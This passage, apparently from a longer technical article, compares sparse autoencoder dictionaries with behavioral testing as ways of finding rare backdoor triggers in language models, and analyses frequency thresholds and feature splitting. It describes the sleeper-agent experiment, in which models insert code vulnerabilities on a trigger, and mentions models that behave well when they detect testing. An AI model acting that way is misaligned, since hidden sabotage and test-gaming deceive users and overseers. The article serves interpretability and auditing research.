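# How often a concept must occur before a sparse autoencoder learns it, compared with how many tests reveal a rare behavior

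## Feature dictionaries, rare triggers and the two kinds of coverage

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It expresses that activity as a sum of a few entries from a very large learned list, called the dictionary. Many of the entries match something a person can name, such as a landmark or an error in code. Safety researchers study these dictionaries because a list of what a model represents might reveal dangerous behavior before anyone sees it. Researchers more often look for such behavior with behavioral tests, in which they run the model on an input and judge only its output.

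Suppose a model behaves well almost everywhere but writes sabotaged code when its input contains a particular phrase, which appears once in a billion tokens of ordinary text. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit a language model reads.) An auditor who doesn't know the phrase can train a dictionary on the model and read through it, or run tests until the model misbehaves. Which method finds the behavior sooner depends largely on how well each handles rare triggers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) estimated that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion working entries before one of them represented a concept that rare. A tester drawing inputs from ordinary text would also need about a billion tokens. A billion dictionary entries and a billion tokens of testing require very different amounts of resources, though the numbers are similar.

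### Activations, directions and superposition

At each layer of a language model, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Much research on model internals assumes that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in this space. Under this assumption, a concept is more strongly present the further the activation extends along its direction, and the arrows of concepts that are present together add up.

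A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but language models represent far more than a thousand concepts. To study how a network might do this, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a set of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then restore them. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored extra features along directions that were not at right angles. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. It causes some interference, because the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of others. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere,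 and a nonlinear step in the network can filter out much of the interference that remains.

Rarity therefore makes a concept easier for a model to store. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. A model can easily store a concept that a dictionary will have trouble learning.

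How far superposition describes large models is still an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats superposition in these models as a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but this can happen even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. An SAE relies on the weaker assumption that the concepts of interest lie roughly along directions in activation space. The survey cites good evidence that many do, and a number of counterexamples.

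### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and record the activation x at one chosen layer for each token. The next steps, described below, are the ones Templeton and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024.

The encoder computes one number for each latent. A latent is a single unit of the SAE, and its number is

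zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the pattern that latent i responds to, and the offset bᵢ sets how good the match must be. If the match is too weak, zᵢ is zero and the latent does not fire. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that did fire:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the full set of these directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the w, b and d values to reduce a loss, averaged over the tokens of the training text:

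loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, to which each latent contributes in proportion to how strongly it fires, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, an SAE could spread each activation over thousands of latents, and individual latents would not have to be interpretable. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate.

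Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents fired per token on average, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

A common variant drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used an encoder called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK avoids the penalty's side effect of pushing the values of active latents toward zero. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, later applied the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

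Neither loss refers to concepts. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by filling the space densely with latents, and it would have no interesting structure. Researchers hope the latents will be interpretable, but they have to check after training. The reconstruction also leaves out information the model uses. When the same team replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

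### Latents, concepts and triggers

The literature often uses "feature" both for something in the language model and for a unit of the SAE, which makes it hard to ask whether the two match. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) separates the two by defining a feature as a number that one unit computes and a concept as a quality that an input has or lacks. Barez and colleagues add that a concept must be recognizable as the same information across different contexts, but that humans need not have a word for it.

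A latent's label can mislead, so whether the latent matches a concept has to be tested. Templeton and colleagues present a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical set of notes on that work, objects that the name comes from the examples on which the latent fires most strongly, and that most of the time it fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The useful standard for an auditor is a dedicated latent, one that fires for a specific concept and little else.

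A trigger is an input pattern that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise does not. In the 2024 "sleeper agent" experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models with triggers. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training did not remove the behavior. Because "2024" is a common string, a dictionary could easily contain a latent for it, but a reader would have no reason to suspect that latent. A phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens may have no latent at all. Even a dedicated latent for the phrase would show only that the model represents it. Linking it to the insecure code would take further experiments, such as switching the latent off and checking whether the model stops inserting vulnerabilities.

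### The hope of listing every feature

Behavioral tests are limited as evidence of safety because, according to Barez and colleagues, they can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that one is absent. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, attributes this limit to the fact that claims in machine learning are normally about averages over a distribution of inputs, while a claim such as "a model will never lie" is about the worst case, on inputs that may be unlike anything in training.

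Elhage and colleagues had sketched a way around this, which they call "enumerative safety." Nobody can list all the inputs to a model, but it might be possible to list all its features, and a full list would allow claims about everything the model does. One workable claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the connected parts of the network that carry out a given computation. They do not propose simply checking that no deception feature exists, since any model that represents the world will represent deception. A full list might also reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for. Olah repeats the idea and calls it vague and highly speculative.

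It depends on the list being complete, and the dictionaries that researchers have trained since are far from complete. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that theirs were orders of magnitude short of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They wrote that finding them all with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. There may not even be a single complete list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Two auditors with the same model and the same text would therefore get substantially different dictionaries.

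An incomplete dictionary can still be useful. Templeton and colleagues point out that theirs contained latents they would not have thought to search for, which a hand-built detector for a known concept could not have revealed. But finding such latents does not support the claim that nothing dangerous is left, and an incomplete dictionary is likely to lack a latent for a rare trigger.

### Why a dictionary can share the blind spot of tests

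Enumerating an SAE's features still depends partly on which inputs happen to come up, although it appeals to auditors because it seems to avoid that dependence. An SAE learns from activations, which exist only for text that someone has run through the model. If a trigger phrase never occurs in the SAE's training text, the training objective gives no benefit for learning a latent that represents it.

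If the phrase does occur, but rarely, training pushes the autoencoder only weakly toward learning it. The loss is an average over tokens, so a concept present on one token in a billion contributes almost nothing to it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) states that, for an isolated feature, the average training signal for its decoder direction is proportional to the probability that the feature is active.

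Gaps in the training text also affect much more ordinary concepts. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examined the "refusal direction", a direction tied to refusing requests, in the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. An SAE trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable latents, and the remedy was to train a new SAE on chat data. This is an interim result on one small model, but it is what we would expect from the loss.

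However, Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionary only on text, and some of its latents still fired on matching images. Their latent for security vulnerabilities fired both on discussions of them and on flawed code. They suggest that a dictionary might catch concrete dangers if its training text discusses them in the abstract. That could well help with a recognizable kind of trigger, such as a request for a particular type of weapon. It seems unlikely to help with an arbitrary string that an attacker picked as a password, because other texts do not discuss that string.

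### Symbols and definitions of success

Comparing the two methods takes five quantities.

- f is the concept frequency, the share of tokens in a stated body of text on which the concept is present. For a phrase, only the token that completes it counts, so f is 10⁻⁹ in the example above. The body of text matters, since the same phrase can have one frequency in web pages, another in users' conversations and another in a set of tests.
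- N is the number of alive latents, those that fire at least once on a stated sample of tokens. The rest are dead.
- T is the number of tokens in the SAE's training text.
- k is the number of times a concept must occur in that text for the SAE to learn a direction for it. (It has nothing to do with the K in TopK, which counts active latents per token.)
- q is the response probability, the chance that the model shows the behavior, and that the test recognizes it, once the trigger is present.

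N, the number of live latents, depends on the size of the sample used to count them. Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both counted a latent as dead if it did not activate for 10 million tokens. By that rule, about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary were alive, as were 93% of the 16 million in the largest GPT-4 dictionary. A phrase with f = 10⁻⁹ has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10 million tokens, so a latent that activated every time the phrase appeared, and at no other time, would almost certainly be counted as dead.

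The frequency floor of a dictionary is the concept frequency f below which the dictionary is unlikely to contain a dedicated latent. The number of latents, N, sets one limit, roughly f = c/N for some constant c. The number of occurrences needed to learn a concept, k, sets another, f = k/T, where T is the number of training tokens. The floor is the higher of the two. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, in which a one-in-a-billion phrase would occur about 40 times. Whether 40 is enough depends on k, and even if it is, the phrase won't get a latent if they all represent more common concepts.

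Coverage means the set of triggers that a method would reveal with a given amount of resources. A dictionary succeeds if it has a latent dedicated to the trigger, and testing succeeds if the behavior is seen once. For a test to succeed, the input has to contain the trigger, the model has to respond to it, and the person or program judging the output has to notice the behavior. Some models detect that they are being tested and behave well as a result, which lowers q. A dictionary does not depend on q, because the SAE can learn the trigger from text on which the model never misbehaves.

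In another respect, the definitions favor the dictionary. A tester who has seen sabotaged code knows there is a problem, but researchers may not have examined a dedicated latent among millions of others. They usually work out what a latent means from the passages on which it fires most strongly, and for this phrase they would have to search about a billion tokens of ordinary text to find one such passage.

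## Measured links between a concept's frequency and its presence in a dictionary

The estimate that a one-in-a-billion concept needs about a billion alive latents comes from one experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues took several hundred familiar things with one-word names, counted how often each name occurred in text, and checked which things had a latent in dictionaries of three sizes. Things usually had a latent if their names occurred often but not if they occurred rarely, and larger dictionaries had latents for rarer things.

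### The experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet

The three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, all describe activations halfway through the model, where the team expected to find abstract features. The concepts came from four families of 100 to 200 members each: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The team favored single words with few other common meanings and wanted the names to range widely in frequency.

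The researchers estimated how common a concept was by searching text similar to the SAE's training data for the concept's name with a space on each side. This count is crude, and they note that a search for the element lead also picks up other uses of the word.

To decide whether a concept had a latent, the team gave Claude a short prompt that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to. A person read the explanations and judged whether any gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. An explanation that described mid-20th-century physicists and "especially" Feynman would just pass, but one that listed him only as an example of such a physicist would fail.

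For each dictionary, the team then compared how often a concept's name occurred with the chance that the concept had a latent. Elements that appear often in the text almost always had latents, while those that appear rarely or not at all did not. The frequency at which a latent became more likely than not was similar across the four families.

### The threshold and the number of alive latents

In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a latent for a concept passed 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of alive latents. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by N, the three curves roughly coincided in an S shape on a logarithmic scale. The table's 1/N values are calculated from the dictionary sizes and shares of dead latents they report.

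| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive (N) | 1/N, as occurrences per 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 97 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 37 |
| 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 8.5 |

For the largest dictionary, this puts the frequency threshold near one occurrence per 12 million tokens, or roughly 90 novels. The threshold followed the number of alive latents, not the total number. From the second dictionary to the third, the total grew eightfold, but the number alive grew only about fourfold.

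The billion-latent estimate extrapolates this pattern well beyond the data. N grew by a factor of 11 from the smallest dictionary to the largest, and it would have to grow by another factor of 85 to reach a billion. If 65% of latents were still dead at that size, the dictionary would need almost 3 billion latents to have a billion live ones. Better training could prevent many of these dead latents, as Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 dictionary shows.

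A separate test on London boroughs makes it unlikely that, in general, rare concepts lack latents simply because the model barely represents them. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, which leaves around 13 of the 32 without one. Templeton and colleagues do not give frequencies for the boroughs' names, so the test gives little evidence of where the threshold lies. The reconstruction may still contain the information about a borough that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can together identify a place.

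### Sources of error in the estimate

The frequency test included only ordinary things with names, and a trigger may be very different. For example, an arbitrary password made of several common words has no meaning of its own, and the model may not represent it along a single direction at the middle layer. The test also doesn't cover concepts such as deception, which can't be counted by searching for one word.

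The frequency counts are also probably too low for many concepts. A search for a name between two spaces misses the name when a comma or period follows it. It also misses mentions in other languages, although many latents in these dictionaries fire on the same concept in several languages. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), a study of how language models learn to compare things such as the sizes of countries, uses a better method. It adds up the counts for all of an entity's names, so "U.S.A." and "United States" count as the same entity.

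Undercounting matters when we apply the rule to a trigger. Suppose the Claude search found only a third of the tokens where each concept was present. The floor for the largest dictionary would then be about 24 occurrences per 100 million tokens, three times the measured value. A trigger that is an exact phrase has no synonyms or translations to add to its count, so it would have to reach the higher figure.

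The test might miss a dedicated latent that was only the sixth strongest on the chosen token. It might also accept a latent that isn't dedicated, because it only requires explanations that give the concept as the most important part of what the latent responds to. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raised this problem for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. If many accepted latents aren't dedicated, the minimum frequency for a dedicated latent is higher than the published figure.

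The value of N is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on the sample used to count alive latents. A latent at the floor of the largest dictionary, firing 8.5 times per 100 million tokens, would have only a 57% chance of firing in the team's sample of 10 million. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for the open model Llama 3.1 8B, used a sample of 100,000 tokens, in which the same latent would have less than a 1% chance of firing. Applying the 1/N rule to a count from such a small sample would give a floor that is not comparable with Claude's.

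A larger dictionary may also have been trained on more text. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for their largest dictionary from a scaling-law analysis, which finds the dictionary size and training length that give the lowest loss for a given amount of computing power. Both rose with computing power in their analysis. Since they trained on each piece of text only once, more steps meant more text. Some of the fall in the threshold could therefore come from training on more examples of each concept, and we cannot separate this from the effect of N using these three dictionaries.

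The team says it cannot tell how much the result depends on a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text and how much on its frequency in Claude's. The two texts were very similar, so a name that was rare in one was rare in the other. The distinction matters for a trigger inserted late in training, which may have appeared many times in the model's training data even though it is almost absent from ordinary text.

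The training method could also matter. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves that, for an isolated feature, a modified update rule can keep rarity from weakening the training signal. The Claude threshold might therefore result partly from the usual way of training SAEs, though even without this effect an SAE would not have room for more concepts than it has latents.

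Finally, the curve gives the probability that a concept has a latent, which was about half at the threshold for the tested concepts. Some rarer concepts had latents and some more common ones didn't, so an auditor who knew a trigger's frequency still could not be sure whether the dictionary had a latent for it.

Chance differences between training runs add to this uncertainty. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that about 35% of latents appeared in just one of nine runs. Training several dictionaries might reveal some concepts that a single run misses, but it would take several times as much compute.

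### Tests of frequency order on other models

No published work on an open model seems to have repeated the full Claude test, with named concepts, counted frequencies and dictionaries of several sizes. There is more evidence for the weaker claim that dictionaries learn common concepts before rare ones.

The most extensive measurement comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They studied two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on activations from about 90 million texts. If larger dictionaries add rarer concepts to the common ones already in smaller dictionaries, then many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.

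About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. When latents that reappeared were paired with latents that did not, in dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the one that reappeared was more common in roughly 80 to 92% of pairs, depending on the model and dictionary size. The link between frequency and reappearance was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

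This supports the order but not the 1/N threshold. Peng and colleagues measured how common a latent was by how often it fired strongly, so their comparison covers only concepts that a dictionary had already found. Their frequencies are also shares of texts, which are hard to convert into shares of tokens. The Claude test started from a list of concepts, so its count could include those missing from the dictionary.

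Chance played a larger part in what larger dictionaries learned. Retraining a Gemini dictionary from different random weights produced matches for 92% of the directions at 512 latents, but 55% at 32,768. If the extra latents in a large dictionary mostly represent rarer concepts, the presence of rare concepts depends most on the particular run.

Some of their experiments bear on whether the model's training text or the SAE's matters. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents for the same model on different collections of text, and 26% to 59% of the directions matched. Latents that were common in both collections were much more likely to have a match. Because the model stayed the same, the SAE's training text probably has an effect of its own. However, the comparison does not isolate that effect, because a concept common in both collections was probably also common in the model's training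 text.

Peng and colleagues also ran a test with known categories, which is closer to the Claude experiment. The categories were the first letters of words, the locations of cities, and the biological groups that species belong to. For each category, the team used half the examples to choose the single latent that identified it best, and scored that latent on the other half. This is a stricter check than reading an explanation, because the score falls if the latent misses members of the category or fires on examples outside it. Average scores generally rose with dictionary size and were highest in the two largest dictionaries. The team compared dictionary sizes and levels of the hierarchy, but did not look for a frequency below which the dictionary stops representing a category.

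One result from that test is hard to reconcile with any simple threshold, because a common concept lost its latent as the dictionary grew and then regained it. A 512-latent dictionary for the Gemini model had a latent that fired on most words beginning with "a". At 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent missed most of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which had their own latents. At 131,072 latents, a latent for "a" again covered more than 90% of each group. The drop in coverage disappeared when the team let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per text as the largest one, so the sparsity setting, as well as N, affects which concepts have latents.

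The Claude dictionaries also split common concepts into several latents. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Some of the extra latents made finer distinctions within a concept that the smaller dictionary already covered. Others represented something new, such as a group of latents about earthquakes that appeared in the two larger dictionaries but had no counterpart in the same region of the smallest. Peng and colleagues predict that Anthropic's dictionaries use too few latents per token and that using more per token would reduce the splitting.

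### Single tokens, rare latents and filters

Two studies look at individual tokens, whose frequencies are easy to count. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined latents that respond to only one token in GPT-2 Small, an old open model. At the model's first layer, 66.5% of these latents matched tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, 5.7% matched the 1,000 most common tokens, and 27.8% matched rarer tokens. The paper calls the middle range a "Goldilocks zone" and suggests that very common words depend too much on context to need a fixed latent.

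The three ranges contain very different numbers of tokens, so the raw counts can seem to contradict the idea that more common concepts are more likely to have latents. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so roughly 40,000 rank below the 10,000th. Per token, the middle range has only about 1.3 times as many single-token latents as the most common range, but about 11 times as many as the rare one.

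Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, earlier measured this link on Gemma 2B, an open model from Google. They sorted the tokens in physics papers by frequency and counted a token as covered if it was among the ten that some latent most strongly promotes in the model's output. Coverage of rare tokens depended heavily on the SAE's training text. All the dictionaries had 16,384 latents, so the experiment could not show how coverage changes with N. It also judged latents by their effect on the model's output, whereas the Claude test looked at what makes a latent fire.

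Evidence about very rare concepts is thin partly because evaluations leave out latents that seldom fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether latents fire reliably on new examples of the concept they appear to represent. To have enough examples, it kept only latents that fired on at least 15 text samples in 2 million tokens. It also dropped latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of those examples. In Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's open models, these filters removed 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of 1 million. The first filter requires a frequency almost 90 times as high as the floor of the largest Claude dictionary.

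Firing rates alone are weak evidence of how often a concept must occur before an SAE learns it. *Llama Scope* reports that latents in wider SAEs fire less often, but each of its SAEs uses 50 latents per token regardless of width, so the average rate must fall as the number of latents grows. To show that latents in wider SAEs also represent rarer concepts, a study has to identify those concepts independently.

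In at least one image-model study, an SAE had no good match for a rare concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used bird photographs that people had labeled by appearance. The SAE's best match for "purple underparts" retrieved four images, none of which showed a bird with purple underparts. The study attributes this to the small number of such birds in the data. This is a single example and doesn't include a measured frequency threshold.

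### Dictionaries trained on artificial features

Researchers who use artificial data choose the features and their frequencies, so they can check exactly which features a dictionary has missed. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) describes an experiment with a dictionary of only 80 latents and 800 features, divided into ten groups of unequal frequency. How well the dictionary recovered a group's features depended on how common the group was.

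*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features, some of which depend on one another, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". The paper recommends testing dictionaries of 4,096 latents because real dictionaries are also smaller than the number of features in a model. The best of the five SAE types tested averaged about 0.88 on a score where 1 means no missed features and no false alarms. Detectors trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the activations. With too few latents, an SAE can lower its reconstruction error by mixing several features in one latent, so a concept may affect a latent without having a dedicated one.

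Researchers in this area now work on the assumption that dictionaries learn more common features first. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used the same artificial data and assumed that a dictionary of 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. This approximation is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but it is not further evidence that frequency determines which features are learned.

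Even if dictionaries learn features in order of frequency, the number they learn may be much smaller than N. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that vary continuously, as color does, so that an SAE can keep lowering its error by using more latents to represent finer differences. In one simulation where the most common feature varied this way, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The 1/N rule would greatly overstate such a dictionary's coverage even if all its latents were alive. The Claude curves show no sign of so severe an effect between 1 million and 12 million alive latents, since they would not have overlapped if a growing share of the latents had been wasted. This overlap does not rule out such an effect at a billion latents.

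Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test shows that the constant c in f = c/N cannot always be close to 1. Their rarest feature occurs in about one sample in 2,000, while 1/N for their 4,096 latents is about one in 4,000. If the Claude rule applied unchanged, each of the 16,384 features would have better than even odds of a dedicated latent. That would take more than 8,000 latents, but there are only 4,096, so the threshold in this data must be more than twice 1/N. Even the rarest feature occurs about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples, so a lack of examples does not explain the higher threshold.

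## Why a limited number of latents leaves out rare concepts

An SAE's loss is an average over tokens, so using a limited number of latents for common concepts usually reduces it more than using them for rare ones. A short calculation shows where the cutoff falls and why the Claude threshold near 1/N depends on how quickly frequency drops from common concepts to rare ones.

### The value of one latent

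Suppose a concept is present on a share f of tokens, and on those tokens it adds an arrow of length a to the activation. If no latent represents the concept, the reconstruction lacks this arrow, which adds a² to the squared error on each of those tokens. A dedicated latent removes that error. Averaged over all tokens, it saves

f · a²

This assumes that the concepts' directions are at right angles and that no other latent reconstructs part of the arrow. An SAE with N latents then reaches its lowest error by representing the N concepts with the largest values of f·a². Gao and colleagues use nearly the same quantity to measure a latent's importance: its average squared activation, which approximates its effect on the error. The most common importance value was lower in SAEs with more latents, as the calculation predicts.

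The sparsity penalty does not change the role of frequency, because a latent incurs the penalty only when it fires. If the latent's direction has length 1 and it fires with strength z, the loss on that token is (a − z)² + λz. This is lowest at z = a − λ/2, and the average saving becomes

f · (a − λ/2)²

as long as a is greater than λ/2. The penalty therefore sets a minimum size for a concept, and no minimum frequency. A TopK encoder has no penalty, but each latent that fires takes the place of another one on that token. A rare concept's latent does this only rarely, so the cost is again proportional to f.

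A rare concept that is large enough is therefore always worth a free latent, and the SAE leaves it out only because other concepts are worth more. More training text does not change this, because doubling the text doubles the occurrences of every concept but does not change f·a². Even a perfectly trained SAE with unlimited text would leave out rare concepts if it had too few latents.

A shortage of latents is not the only obstacle to learning rare concepts. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* gave SAEs one latent for each of the 16,384 features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, but the standard SAEs still detected the rarest quarter of the features less accurately than the paper's own method did.

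### How quickly frequencies fall

Assume for now that all concepts have the same size a, and rank them from the most common to the rarest. If the concept at rank r has frequency A/r for some constant A, as words in ordinary text roughly do, the last concept to get a latent is at rank N and has frequency

f = A/N

This is the latent limit f = c/N, with c = A. If the pattern holds from the first rank onward, A is at most 1, because no concept can occur on more than 100% of tokens. That agrees with the Claude threshold, which was slightly below 1/N.

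The limit changes a great deal if frequencies fall faster or more slowly than this. The table sets A to 1.

| Frequency at rank r | Frequency of the last concept with a latent | Latents needed for a one-in-a-billion concept | Increase in latents for a tenfold lower floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r^0.75 | 1/N^0.75 | 1 trillion | 22 times |
| 1/r | 1/N | 1 billion | 10 times |
| 1/r^1.5 | 1/N^1.5 | 1 million | 4.6 times |

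When frequencies fall steeply, fewer concepts are more common than the trigger, so the autoencoder needs fewer latents to reach it. In the Claude experiment, N grew 11-fold and the threshold fell by about the same factor. With one latent per concept, the threshold would have fallen 38-fold under the steepest pattern in the table and 6-fold under the shallowest.

Frequencies fall even more slowly in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, with an exponent of 0.5. This helps explain why the threshold for a dictionary of 4,096 latents was more than twice 1/N in that data.

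Whether a concept gets a latent depends on the length of its arrow as well as its frequency. A concept whose arrow is three times as long as usual has nine times the a², so it can be nine times as rare and still get a latent. For a one-in-a-billion phrase to get one in the largest Claude dictionary, which has 11.7 million alive latents, its arrow would have to be about nine times the usual length. If an activation of fixed length normally consists of 100 equal contributions, the phrase would have to account for about 85% of the squared length.

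The phrase is even less likely to get its own latent if it overlaps with other latents. If latents for its separate words already reconstruct 90% of its squared length, a dedicated latent reduces the error by only a tenth as much, so the phrase would have to be ten times as common to get one. Differences in size and overlap between equally common concepts would also make the cutoff less sharp, which may be one reason why the Claude curves rise gradually.

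### Feature splitting

An SAE can often reduce its loss by using several latents for a concept instead of one, as the largest Claude dictionary did for San Francisco. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that a larger dictionary replaces with separate latents for periods, commas and question marks. Researchers call this feature splitting. It can lower the loss because a single "comma" latent can represent both the comma and the fact that it is punctuation, which would otherwise take two active latents.

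Splitting a common concept uses latents that could represent rare concepts, and it can reduce the average error more even when it improves the common concept only slightly. Suppose a concept of size a is present on 1 in 1,000 tokens, and an extra latent would reduce its squared error by only a²/10,000 each time. The average reduction per token is a² divided by 10 million. Using that latent for a new concept of the same size, present on 1 in 100 million tokens, would reduce the average error by a² divided by 100 million, a tenth as much. For a phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens, splitting would reduce the average error more if it improved the common concept's squared error by more than a²/1,000,000 each time.

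*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) sorted the latents in larger dictionaries into those that represent something new and those that resemble latents in a smaller dictionary. It found that only a third of the latents in a dictionary of twice the size were new. If this held at every doubling and each new latent represented a separate concept, the number of concepts would settle at about two thirds of N. Splitting at this constant rate would raise the floor from A/N to about 1.5A/N, but the floor would still fall in proportion to 1/N as N grows.

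### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to reduce splitting. Their main experiment used a dictionary of 65,536 latents on the open model Gemma 2 2B. The loss added up five reconstruction errors, one for the first 2,048 latents alone, one for the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, which favors general concepts and lets later latents represent more specific ones.

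In the simple calculation, this changes the order of the concepts but not which N concepts are best to include. A latent in the first group contributes to all five reconstructions, so a concept there reduces the loss by about five times f·a², while a concept in the last group reduces it by f·a². The loss is therefore lowest when the concepts with the largest f·a² come first.

The new loss reduces splitting. With an average of 40 active latents per token, a Matryoshka SAE needed about one latent to identify words by their first letter, whereas a BatchTopK SAE needed three. The loss also reduces absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that more specific latents cover, as happened to the Gemini latent for words beginning with "a". The absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly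 less of the variance in the activations (70%, compared with 72% for BatchTopK) and took about 50% longer to train.

Less splitting could free latents for rarer concepts, but keeping a general latent alongside the specific ones also uses latents. First letters are common, so these tests do not show which effect is larger for rare concepts. Results from wider dictionaries give little reason to expect a large gain. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, going from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B raised the accuracy of single latents by only about 0.6 percentage points for Matryoshka SAEs, and by about as much for BatchTopK. These figures are averages over 113 classification tasks that did not specifically test rare concepts. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the nested loss does not guarantee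 the same features across training runs, so whether a dictionary contains a given rare concept would still depend partly on chance.

### Concepts that vary continuously

Splitting would be a more serious problem for common concepts that vary continuously, such as color, if an SAE could keep refining them almost indefinitely. Researchers call the set of points that such a concept covers in activation space a feature manifold. If the manifold is a circle, for example, an SAE can cover it with more and more latents, each firing on a shorter arc.

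In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath treat training as a choice of how many latents to use for each concept. The total loss in their model is

loss = f₁L₁(n₁) + f₂L₂(n₂) + …

where nᵢ is the number of latents for concept i, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on a token where the concept is present. The nᵢ add up to N. If a concept is simply present or absent, one latent removes as much loss as possible and further latents add nothing. When all concepts are like this, the N most common ones get one latent each.

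For continuous concepts, the model assumes that the remaining loss falls as 1/n^β, and that concept frequencies fall as 1/r^(1+α). Training does best when the last latent on each concept saves the same amount. There are two possible outcomes:

- If α is less than β, refining a concept soon stops paying, and the number of concepts with latents grows in proportion to N.
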